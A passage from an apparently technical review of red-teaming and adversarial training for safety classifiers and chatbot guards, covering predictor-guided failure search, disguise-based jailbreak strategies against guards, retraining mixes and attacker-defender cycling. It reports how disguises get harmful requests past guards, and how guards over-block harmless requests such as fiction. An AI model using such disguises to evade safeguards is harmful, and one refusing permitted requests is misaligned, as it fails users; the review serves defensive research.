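where $g$ measures how hard the start is and $h$ how clumsy the version is. If an old version is 100 times clumsier, its log contains 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The value of $h$ for the finished agent is still hard to learn, but the search doesn't need it, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

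Real agents don't fit this formula exactly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in ways that earlier versions never did.

### How much faster it was

They compared the predictor-guided search with random testing on five agents in each setting. The table gives medians.

| | Car | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
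| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training $f$ | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Reduction in time | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The time savings are smaller mainly because training $f$ took 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the robot. $f$ only has to be trained once, so a searcher who wants many failures gains more than one who stops at the first.

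Relying more heavily on $f$ helped, and the highest-scoring starts were in fact dangerous. For the robot, the median was 173 episodes when choosing from 1,000 starts, 33 when choosing from 10,000, and 11 when choosing from 100,000.

The predictor had also learned more than a list of old failures. A method that only reran the starts that had caused failures in training needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the robot. For one of the five robots, none of the old failures recurred. The car had fewer than 20 old failures that could occur on ordinary tracks, and none of those recurred.

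### What followed

Software testing researchers adopted the method directly. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) kept the predictor but replaced the random draws with a search. Their tool, INDAGO, can start from a recorded failure and repeatedly change it to raise the predicted failure probability, using the predictor's gradients to choose which feature to change. Across a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50% more failures than the original sampling method, and more varied ones. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) made variety an explicit second goal. A developer who wants to retrain a system needs many different failures, while the original proposition concerns only the first.

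In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this line of work. First, training logs go out of date. When they reran the finished agents from logged starting points, about 60% of the recorded failures in the parking and humanoid tasks ended in success, as did 38% in the driving task. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Second, earlier comparisons counted every failure, even when a search had started from a recorded failure and only reproduced it.

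They therefore counted only new failures. Unlike the earlier predictors, theirs simulates the episode step by step before estimating whether it ends in failure. The table gives the average number of new failures in 50 tests when they used ten copies of the predictor together.

| Task | Random testing | Top scorers from a random pool | Genetic search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
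| Humanoid | at most 4 | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Driving | fewer than 1 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The method in the second column is similar to the 2018 method and performs well. Active search is clearly better only for parking. In the driving task, genetic search found 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor may keep the search close to a known failure, while a less accurate one lets it move further away. They did not test whether retraining on the new failures improves the agents.

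Researchers have also used learned predictors to search text. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for messages that would make a chatbot, BlenderBot-3B, give an offensive reply. A classifier graded each reply for offensiveness. The predictor estimated that grade from the message alone, and the researchers updated it as results came in. They could train it on the target itself because failures were fairly common and the grades made near misses informative. Each method could test 20,000 messages, which were either taken from a pool of a million written by a language model or developed from messages in that pool.

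| Method | Messages that drew an offensive reply |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 0.8% |
| Language model shown examples from the pool | 5.4% to 7.4% |
| Predictor choosing from the pool | 10.3% |
| Language model trained on successful messages | 12.0% |
| Predictor choosing messages and replacing words | 39.1% |

These results overstate how well the language-model attackers did. Unlike the predictor, both needed the chatbot's replies to the entire pool of a million queries before they started. At a failure rate of 0.8%, those replies would already have included about 8,000 failures. However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures their automated grader confirmed may be false positives.

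Another approach, the cross-entropy method, tests a batch of samples, keeps the failures and shifts later samples towards them. Uesato and colleagues rejected it because their agents failed so rarely that there would be no failures to keep. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the method to language models and finds that their failures are concentrated in parts of the input space.

Learning from a weaker version has reappeared too, mostly as a way to estimate how often a language model fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses the change that safety training made to a model's word probabilities. It measures the failure rate where failures are common, then extrapolates back to the safer model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

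A related method, from *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, mixes the target model with one that fails more often. One objection is that the method can miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the target occasionally calls users "numbskull" or "buffoon", while the other model only uses "numbskull". Mixing in more of the other model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the estimate leaves out the risk of "buffoon".

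### What a blind spot costs

If a predictor ranks all of a system's failures in the top 1% of cases, testing only those cases makes each test 100 times as likely to find a failure. For a system that fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary cases, this reduces the expected number of tests needed to find a failure from 100,000 to 1,000. At a minute per test, that takes about 17 hours instead of 1,667. Scoring about 100,000 candidates to select those 1,000 adds less than two minutes at a millisecond each.

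Picking the best of $n$ draws comes close to this if $n$ is large enough and the failures are spread evenly through the top 1%. With $n=100$, the highest scorer is in the top 1% only 63% of the time, and the search needs about 1,580 tests. With $n=1{,}000$, it needs about 1,000. But if all the failures lie in the lower half of that top 1%, $n=100$ needs about 2,100 tests and $n=1{,}000$ needs about 76,000. The larger draw does worse because it nearly always picks a harmless case with an even higher score, which is the second of the 2018 reasons for caution.

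Now suppose the predictor ranks half the failures in the top 1% and the other half so low that the search never tests them.

| Search | Expected tests to find a failure |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 100,000 |
| Predictor that ranks all failures in the top 1% | 1,000 |
| Predictor blind to half the failures | 2,000 |
| The same predictor, after retraining fixes the failures it can find | Never finds one |

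The blind predictor still makes the search 50 times faster, so the developers see nothing wrong. They find about ten failures in 20,000 tests, retrain the system until all failures of that kind are gone, then run another 20,000 tests and find none. If the predictor could find all the remaining failures, they would have expected about ten in the second run, and the chance of finding none would have been only 1 in 22,000. The system still fails in 1 of every 200,000 cases, but the developers have good reason to think it is fixed.

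Uesato and colleagues had some evidence that their predictor did not miss failures in this way. They used it in importance sampling, which estimates a failure rate from deliberately skewed samples, and the estimates matched counts from millions of random episodes. But their main test accepted any estimate within a factor of three, so a predictor that missed half the failures could have passed, although they report similar results with other margins. The check was also possible only because simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers. For settings where episodes are harder to run, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

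### Choosing an attacker

An outsider who sees only the classifier's verdicts will usually do best by having people or a language model write the attacks, since both can draw on knowledge of ways to disguise harmful requests. If the outsider also sees scores, a program can use them to refine attacks that nearly succeed. Developers attacking their own classifier also have its weights, and should use them if real attackers will have them too.

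For any attacker, the expected cost of $k$ distinct confirmed failures is roughly

$$K + \frac{kc}{r},$$

where $K$ is the cost of setting the attacker up, $c$ is the cost of one attempt including any labelling, and $r$ is the share of attempts that produce a new, real failure. Suppose a prompted language model costs nothing to set up and \$6.70 per failure, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning costs \$5,000 to train and \$1 per failure after that. The trained attacker becomes cheaper only after about 880 failures. A team that wants 200 examples for a first round shouldn't train one.

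The share $r$ falls as an attacker runs out of new tricks, even if its success rate stays high. In the driving task above, about nine in ten of the failures found by the genetic search were copies. It makes sense to track how much effort each new failure has recently taken and switch attackers when another would take less. Some of the budget should still go to random sampling and to people with fresh ideas, because an attacker's results cannot reveal the failures it never finds.

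In later rounds, when failures are scarce, developers may want to search with a predictor trained on the failures of earlier classifier versions. Retraining has deliberately removed many of those failures, so the old log may consist mainly of cases that are already fixed. Developers can first rerun the old cases through the current classifier to see which still fail. This takes much less work than rerunning a robot, because a harmful request remains harmful under the same rule and only the classifier's score needs updating.

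## Retraining the classifier on the failures found

Once the labeller has confirmed a batch of failures, the developers have to decide how to train on it. Adding a thousand new examples to several million old ones would barely change the classifier's scores. But if they trained on the new examples alone, every example would be labelled "harmful", and the classifier could fit them all by blocking everything.

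### The training mix

Published adversarial training methods use very different mixes of examples. Dinan and colleagues used nine safe messages for each offensive one. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers on tasks such as detecting spam and let attacked examples grow to 80% of the 1,000 examples in each round. The attacked examples included both spam and legitimate email, so the classifier couldn't fit them by always giving the same answer. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the security company Sangfor runs in production. For each new threat, they retrain it on about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless.

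A batch with equal numbers of each label can still give the guard much more to learn from one label than the other. Suppose the deployed guard blocks nearly everything written in classical Chinese, which attackers have recently used as a disguise. It already classifies the harmful examples correctly, though only because they are in classical Chinese, and nearly all its mistakes are on the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues therefore run each batch through the deployed guard and shift the mix towards the label it gets wrong. When they reversed this shift as a test, the retrained guard performed worse.

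Developers can also upsample rare harmful cases, either by repeating each one several times or by multiplying its loss. As with the questions about bean protein, the best score for a group of cases that the classifier can't tell apart is the share $p$ labelled harmful. If each harmful case counts $w$ times, the best score becomes

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $w = 100$, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.09. The scores of all the other groups rise too, and the groups stay in the same order. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, upsampling therefore does no more than lowering the threshold would. A real classifier has limited capacity and training time, and upsampling helps it use more of both to separate harmful cases from similar harmless ones.

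### Old attacks and old checkpoints

A classifier trained only on the latest failures may stop catching earlier ones. Replay reduces this risk by mixing old attacks into each round of training. Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacks to a pool every round and drew that round's attacked examples from the whole pool. They used every attack in the pool for the first four rounds. After that, the pool exceeded the limit of 800 attacked examples per round, so they had to select which attacks to include.

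They ranked every attack by how recent it was and by how large the current classifier's loss on it was, and averaged the two ranks to get $r$. They then sampled attacks with weights proportional to $e^{0.005r}$. By the tenth round, the pool holds 2,000 attacks, and one ranked highest on both lists has about 22,000 times the weight of one ranked lowest on both. An attack from the first round that has started to work again has a low rank for recency but a high one for loss, so $r$ is about 1,000 and its weight is about 150 times that of an equally old attack that the classifier handles well. The rule brings back attacks the classifier has forgotten without using much of each round on ones it still catches.

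Howe and colleagues also started each round from the previous round's weights, as did Ming and colleagues. This takes less compute than training from scratch and keeps much of what the classifier has learned. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single guard on ten kinds of attack in turn, without ever going back to the original weights, and reports that it still caught the earlier kinds. But reusing weights also keeps old mistakes. If a false label from the second round taught the guard to block questions about beans, deleting the label later won't stop the guard from blocking them. Occasionally retraining from scratch on the corrected pool would remove such errors.

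### Resetting the threshold

Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a typical training mix, so retraining tends to raise scores. In the upsampling example, a threshold of 0.05 on the old scores corresponds to 0.84 on the new ones. Developers who kept the threshold at 0.05 would block far more harmless requests.

To avoid this, the developers can run the new classifier on harmless traffic not used in training and find the threshold that blocks the same share as before. If that share is 0.1%, the threshold is the score that only 10 of 10,000 harmless exchanges reach. They can then compare the misses of the old and new classifiers fairly. A separate sample of harmless requests in odd formats is also useful, because ordinary traffic contains too few of them to show whether the classifier over-blocks them.

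Some guards write "safe" or "unsafe" instead of giving a score. Developers can calculate a score from the probability that the model assigns to each word. If they use only the word, they have no threshold to adjust, and the training mix largely determines how cautious the guard is.

### Model size

A classifier may fail to fit the new examples at all, as Ziegler and colleagues found. One possible reason is that it is too small, which is hard to tell from its accuracy on ordinary data. Howe and colleagues trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and before any attack the smallest detected spam with 98% accuracy and the largest with 99%.

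With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reduce attack success to a given rate, though they used more computation. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on unattacked data usually held steady or improved, whereas Dinan and colleagues had seen it fall.

The attacks used in training were meaningless strings at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the strings to a point 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, but smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the strings came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The classifiers had apparently learned a defence that depended on where the strings appeared.

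### Learning the attacker's style

A classifier can fit all the new examples without learning to recognize harm. Suppose an attacker disguises every request as a scene from a play, and the training data contain 1,000 harmful plays and no harmless ones. The rule "block all plays" then classifies all of those plays correctly, and it also catches every new attack in a test made by the same attacker. In use, it blocks people who are writing harmless plays and misses the same harmful requests when they are written as crossword clues.

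Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of shortcut in probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal states. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. But after training on one collection of harmful questions, the best probe caught only 30.5% of those in another, HarmBench, and the worst caught none.

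A test of what the probes had learned used a language model to replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the harmful versions of the HarmBench requests correctly classified only 21% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When the language model rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes classified 90% to 100% of them correctly, which showed that the phrasing had affected the results more than the content had.

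A classifier can do better if phrasing no longer predicts the label. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also trained a classifier on internal states, but used prompts that covered all four combinations of direct or disguised and harmful or harmless. The classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time, so the internal states seem to contain usable information about harm. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and Wang's probes had also looked nearly perfect when tested that way.

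Ming and colleagues apply each new disguise to both harmful and harmless requests. Most of the harmless ones are ordinary, but 20% to 30% have to be close to the boundary with harm. When the threat is a new kind of harm in plain language, such as help with gambling, every harmless example is on the same topic, for instance advice against gambling, so the guard can't classify requests by topic alone.

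Guards that store past attacks instead of retraining also tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble a stored attack, according to *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own system, each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a harmful request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. This system refused 7% to 14% of the harmless requests in a test of AI agents, while earlier guards refused 28% to 85%.

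### DARWIN's training rounds

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes disguised harmless prompts in a complete adversarial training loop. The attacker is a language model that draws on a pool of written disguise strategies and gets only verdicts from the guard. When a disguise fails, the attacker adds another on top, favouring sequences that have worked before. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200, and each new strategy must succeed in at least 80% of trials against a test chatbot before it joins the pool.

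The guard starts as a version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters. It needed the help. With all 200 strategies, the attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past Qwen3Guard, using 2.7 queries on average. Each of the 20 training rounds has four steps:

1. Draw harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections.
2. Disguise each prompt, trying up to 20 times to find a version that the guard misjudges. If every attempt fails, keep the last one.
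3. Have a separate language model discard any version that changes the task or the correct label.
4. Train the guard on 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, together with the 250 originals, starting from the previous round's weights.

Over 20 rounds this adds up to 10,000 examples, only 1,000 of them harmful. They include some disguised prompts that the guard already judged correctly, because step 2 keeps failed attempts. Qi and colleagues do not describe replaying old attacks, and rely on the previous weights to retain what the guard learned in earlier rounds.

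The guard minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(x), y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version, and the label $y$ is the same for both. The cross-entropy $\ell$ is $-\ln s$ for a harmful prompt and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a harmless one, where $s$ is the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe". The weight $\lambda$ is 1, so both terms count equally. The scores in this example are invented:

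| Prompt | Score, original | Score, disguised | Loss, original | Loss, disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Harmless | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

Nearly all the loss comes from the disguised versions of the prompts, so training concentrates on them. The loss on the original prompts stays small unless the classifier starts to misjudge them, in which case that loss grows and training corrects those errors too.

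Now suppose the guard uses the shortcut and scores every disguised prompt 0.90. The loss on the harmful prompt drops from 1.66 to 0.16, while the loss on the harmless one rises from 1.24 to 2.34. With nine harmless prompts to each harmful one, as in DARWIN, the average loss rises from 1.29 to 2.12, so training pushes the guard away from the shortcut. If the harmless prompts had appeared only in their original form, the shortcut would not have raised their loss.

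The guard could also score every disguised prompt at 0.10, because one in ten is harmful, but its average loss on those prompts would still be 0.33. To bring the loss close to zero, it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones despite the disguise.

Qi and colleagues tested this reasoning by removing parts of the harmless data. The table shows the share of harmless prompts the guard let through. PIQA contains everyday common-sense questions, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

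| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one. Qi and colleagues suggest this may reflect extra caution. The drop on PIQA is surprising because its questions aren't disguised. However, the test put each question and its answer choices into a single prompt, and a guard that had learned to associate odd formats with harm might well have flagged these prompts.

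Even the full version blocks one in five JBB-Benign requests. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to expose over-blocking, and using them probably helped on a test of the same kind.

### Fixed and evolving attackers

The attacker in DARWIN changes along with the guard. To test whether this matters, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. They compared the guards' recall on harmful prompts, averaged over nine public test sets.

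| Guard | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before retraining | 84.7% |
| Trained on a fixed set of attacks from the 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

About half of the ten-point gain came from training on a fixed set of strong attacks. Generating new attacks against the current guard each round added about 3 points, and letting the attacker evolve added another 2.5. Without feedback from the guard, the attacker with a growing pool of strategies did slightly worse than the one with a fixed pool of 200, so a larger pool alone doesn't explain the benefit.

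The gains behind these averages vary widely between test sets. About two-fifths of the gain over Qwen3Guard comes from one test set, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. On HarmBench it rose only from 98.2% to 99.0%. The comparison also covers only recall, which can rise because a guard has become more cautious, as the experiments with harmless data had shown. Qi and colleagues used the guard's written verdicts, so they had no threshold they could adjust to equalise over-blocking between versions. They list only one random seed, so a gap of a point or two could be chance.

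### Attacks from other stages and other families

Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages, as the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies in steps of 25. They then ran every attacker against every guard on HarmBench, allowing up to 60 queries per request, and tabulated the attack success of each pairing in a cross-play matrix. The attacker from the 150-strategy stage beat the guard from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of requests. Later guards resisted the early attackers better than early guards did, so training without replay had not made this guard forget its old defences.

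A harder test used whole families of attacks that were excluded from the training of every version of the attacker and guard. Attacks were grouped into families by how they work, not by their wording. Applying 30 strategies from the excluded families to 100 harmful requests gave a fixed set of test prompts. The share of these prompts that got through fell from 54% for the 50-strategy guard to 26% for the final one. It fell only to 38% without feedback from the guard, and only to 49% with a pool fixed at 50 strategies.

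The retraining therefore also helped the guard against disguises it had not seen, but 26% of these unfamiliar attacks still work. If tries were independent, an attacker would need 3.8 on average, up from 1.9 at the 50-strategy stage, and would succeed within ten tries 95% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some requests may fail under every disguise, and the chatbot behind the guard might refuse some of those that get through. But nobody adapted these prompts to the guard, and an attacker who could see its verdicts would probably do better.

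The 200-strategy attacker also beat chatbots released by two earlier projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment, which had trained them against attackers that changed over time. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against four of these chatbots. Those rates can't be compared with the 26%, because the attacker could adapt to each chatbot's replies over as many as 60 queries and the chatbots had never trained against it. Qi and colleagues designed and ran all of these tests themselves, and another team's attacker might find different weaknesses in their guard.

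### Training on instructions instead of labels

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains part of its guard on better and worse ways to handle a request. A small classifier first sends any request it labels safe straight to the chatbot. For the others, a guard model writes instructions that summarise the request, name its risks and explain what the chatbot may still answer. The chatbot receives these instructions instead of the request. Another language model then scores the chatbot's reply from 1 (full compliance with a harmful request) to 10 (a fully safe answer).

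The guard model learns from pairs of instructions for the same request, one that led to a reply scoring above 8.5 and one that led to a reply scoring below it, with a gap of more than one point. It learns to imitate the better instructions, and a second term in the loss favours them over the worse ones:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds of writing the better instructions}}{\text{odds of writing the worse ones}}\right).$$

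The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 when the odds are equal and falls to 0.41 when the better instructions have twice the odds.

False alarms do less damage with this design because the chatbot can still give a partial answer. On harmful requests, its replies averaged 2.1 on a four-point helpfulness scale. With Qwen3Guard, the average was 1.0, the score for a flat refusal.

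The guard model never receives a request that the small classifier passes, and the small classifier is still trained on harm labels. Li and colleagues trained on 80 harmful requests, each disguised by two attack methods, and 160 undisguised harmless requests. Because only the harmful requests were disguised, a classifier could separate the two groups by recognising the attacker's style alone.

The researchers later retrained the classifier with attacks from a third method, TAP. On attacks originally aimed at one chatbot, Qwen-7B, the share it missed fell from 15.3% to 0.9% for TAP and from 14.7% to 1.3% for PAIR, a method it had not trained on. Both methods use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, so their attacks may share a style. The classifier could have learned to recognize that style or the harmful content of the requests, and a test with only harmful requests can't show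 which. Rewriting harmless requests in the same way and counting how many the classifier blocks would help to tell.

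## Repeating the loop over many rounds

After each retraining, most attacks from the last round stop working, so the attacker has to search parts of the failure region $F$ that it didn't need to search before. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt like this, which is partly why DARWIN's guard did better against an attacker that changed along with it. But repeated rounds can also make no progress if each retraining undoes an earlier one.

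### Going round in circles

Suppose a classifier has so little capacity that it can block attack pattern A or B, but not both. It starts by blocking A, so the attacker uses B and every attack gets through. The developers retrain the classifier on those failures. It then blocks B but lets A through, so the attacker switches to A. If this continues, the attacker succeeds in every round, even though each retraining fixes all the failures from the round before.

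Now suppose the classifier tosses a coin for each request to decide which pattern to block. Whichever pattern the attacker picks, it gets through half the time. More generally, if the classifier blocks A with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds with probability $1-p$ using A and $p$ using B, and will choose whichever pattern is more likely to succeed. The classifier therefore does best with $p = 1/2$. If the attacker also picks its pattern by coin toss, the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

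The learner's best mix of blocking A and B changes if one pattern is more harmful. If a success with A does three times as much harm as a success with B, the expected harm per try is $3(1-p)$ for A and $p$ for B. These are equal at $p = 3/4$, so the learner should block A three-quarters of the time, and the attacker can expect 0.75 units of harm per try.

Choosing between the two classifiers by coin toss is a weak defence in a deployed system, because an attacker who can resend the same request needs only two tries on average. Running both classifiers and blocking whatever either one flags would stop both patterns, but it doubles the computation and can nearly double over-blocking. Mixing is more useful when applied to the attackers during training. A classifier trained against a mixture of old and new attackers gains nothing by fixing one pattern if that makes it fail on the other.

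### What an equilibrium guarantees

Without the coin, the example has no equilibrium, because one side can always do better by switching. Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually assume the learner can move smoothly between its options, and randomising makes this possible. But these proofs don't provide a practical way to find one.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, go further and prove that a particular training loop converges. Their guard, DuoGuard, is a true safety classifier, and its attacker is a language model that writes new training texts in several languages. In simplified notation, with $C$ for the classifier and $G$ for the generator, they study

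$$\min_C \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim G}\big[-\ln C(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_0).$$

The first term is the classifier's average loss on the generated texts. The second penalises the generator for moving away from its original version, $G_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed classifier, the generator's best response multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{\text{loss}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

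The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot. Suppose the original generator produces a certain attack once in a million texts, and the classifier's loss is 5 on that attack and close to zero on everything else.

| $\beta$ | Share of generated texts that use the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% |

The generator stays so close to its starting point when $\beta$ is large that it rarely finds the attack, but when $\beta$ is small it writes almost nothing except that attack.

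Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and that, for a suitable $\beta$, the updates converge to it at a steady rate. The proof assumes that each side can compute its exact best response and that the classifier can assign any probability to any text. A real network has limited capacity, like the classifier that could block only A or B, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained guard will reach the equilibrium.

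Deng and colleagues' practical version has some sensible protections against cycling. For each labelled seed text, the generator writes several new ones, using different instructions for safe and harmful seeds so that the label should carry over. The researchers add the texts that the classifier gets wrong to a growing training set and retrain the classifier from scratch on the whole set. They then train the generator to prefer texts that fooled the classifier over those that didn't. The training set includes misjudged safe texts as well as harmful ones, so retraining also corrects over-blocking. The method still depends on filtering out texts whose meaning has changed by accident.

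Deng and colleagues report that their 0.5-billion-parameter classifier beat larger guards by nearly 10% on English test sets and ran 4.5 times faster. Those guards had different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from repeating the loop.

### When one side stops learning

If a trained attacker converges on one type of attack, the classifier trains on the same failure thousands of times. Once that failure is fixed, the attacker's success rate drops sharply, and the classifier looks much safer than it is.

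One side can also outrun the other. Many of these loops use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several tries at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every try gets the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. With four tries per prompt and a success probability of $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

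$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

This is 88% when half of all tries succeed, 19% when one in 20 succeeds and 4% when one in 100 succeeds. It is also 19% when one in 20 fails and 4% when one in 100 fails. An attacker that almost always succeeds or almost always fails therefore learns very slowly.

*CHASE* ran into this problem with its defender, a chatbot that learns to refuse disguised requests. The chatbot had always answered the disguised requests in its training data, and reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on them only from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many replies to each request and trained the chatbot to imitate the best refusals, using another model's refusals where the chatbot had produced none. A classifier avoids this problem because it can learn the right answer from a labelled example even if it has never given that answer itself.

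### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix can reveal these problems. For the cycling example, the attack success rates would look like this.

| Attacker | Classifier 1 (blocks A) | Classifier 2 (blocks B) | Classifier 3 (blocks A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uses B) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 (uses A) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 (uses B) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each attacker beats the classifier of its own round, so every entry on the diagonal is 100%. This would be true whether the two sides were cycling or both kept improving. The first row shows that they are cycling, because attacker 1 fails against classifier 2 but succeeds again against classifier 3. If the classifier were steadily improving, attack success would fall from left to right in every row.

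*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) builds a matrix of this kind for a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions, such as changing a scheduled payment. The guardrail is a language model that follows written instructions, and each update rewrites the instructions without changing the model's weights. When the guardrail rejects an action, it sends a message to help the agent correct its mistake, and the attacker can read the message too. The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal.

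They alternated between updating the attacker and the guardrail, starting with the attacker, until each had been updated four times. The table shows attack success against each guardrail. The second column is for the attacker that was newest when the guardrail was written, and the third is for the attacker trained next.

| Guardrail | Newest attacker at the time | Next attacker | Average over all saved attackers |
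|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 51.0% |
| First update | 35.9% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Second update | 31.2% | 35.9% | 32.7% |
| Third update | 37.5% | 39.1% | 32.7% to 37.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the first update, and the average stopped falling after the second. The attacker recovered slightly after each update, gaining about one, three and one extra successes across the 65 scenarios.

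The matrix also shows signs of forgetting. The second attacker version succeeded on 31.2% of scenarios against the second update. It was also the strongest of all the saved attackers against the third update, so it must have succeeded there at least 39.1% of the time. The third update therefore left the guardrail weaker against this attacker than the second update had, by about five scenarios. Man and colleagues kept the second update, which had the lowest average attack success and the lowest worst case (35.9%), and let agents finish more of their legitimate tasks under attack than any other version.

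These numbers come from the same 65 scenarios used for training, so they can be used to choose a version but not to estimate how well it works elsewhere. On new scenarios, with the same agent and guardrail models as in training, the chosen guardrail cut the attack success rate from 95.0% to 31.1%.

To limit forgetting, Man and colleagues choose opponents from all saved versions. They treat the cross-play matrix as a game and solve it for the mixture of attackers that does best against the guardrails' best response, then add a small chance of picking any other version. Attack success on the new scenarios was 36.2% when they used only the newest opponent, and 35.8% when they kept the attacker's written tactics empty throughout. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of five points could be partly due to chance.

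### Attack success can rise while harm falls

CHASE reports three iterations of training and shows why attack success alone is not enough to judge progress. Its harm score is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises from 0 to 1 as the reply becomes more convincing and specific. The second column in the table gives the average harm score over five attack methods that the defender never trained on. The other columns describe the attacker trained in the loop, and the last is that attacker's average harm score divided by its success rate.

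| Iteration | Harm score, held-out attacks | Trained attacker's success rate | Trained attacker's harm score | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | | | |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

By the third iteration, three-quarters of attacks avoided a refusal, but the replies were much less useful to the attacker. A developer who tracked only the share of attacks that avoided a refusal would have concluded that the defender was getting worse.

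The attacker's reward may explain the change. It is zero for a refusal, but a vague reply still earns something. An attack that earns 0.3 in 80% of tries averages 0.24, which beats the 0.20 average of one that earns the full 1.0 in 20% of tries. As full answers become rarer, the attacker can do better by collecting vague replies. A learner trained on the resulting attacks gets more and more mild cases and fewer serious ones.

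The defender's gains varied by attack. PAIR remained the most effective of the five attacks, and translating requests into less common languages worked better on one test set after training than before. After the first iteration, the defender's score on a test of general helpfulness had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and was especially likely to refuse those involving fiction and games. The later reductions in harm may have come with more refusals.

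### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains a chatbot to refuse disguised requests, but it switches between training the attacker and the defender much more often than CHASE does. Each side trains for 15 steps while the other is frozen. The attacker first had to be trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary chatbot often refused to write attacks.

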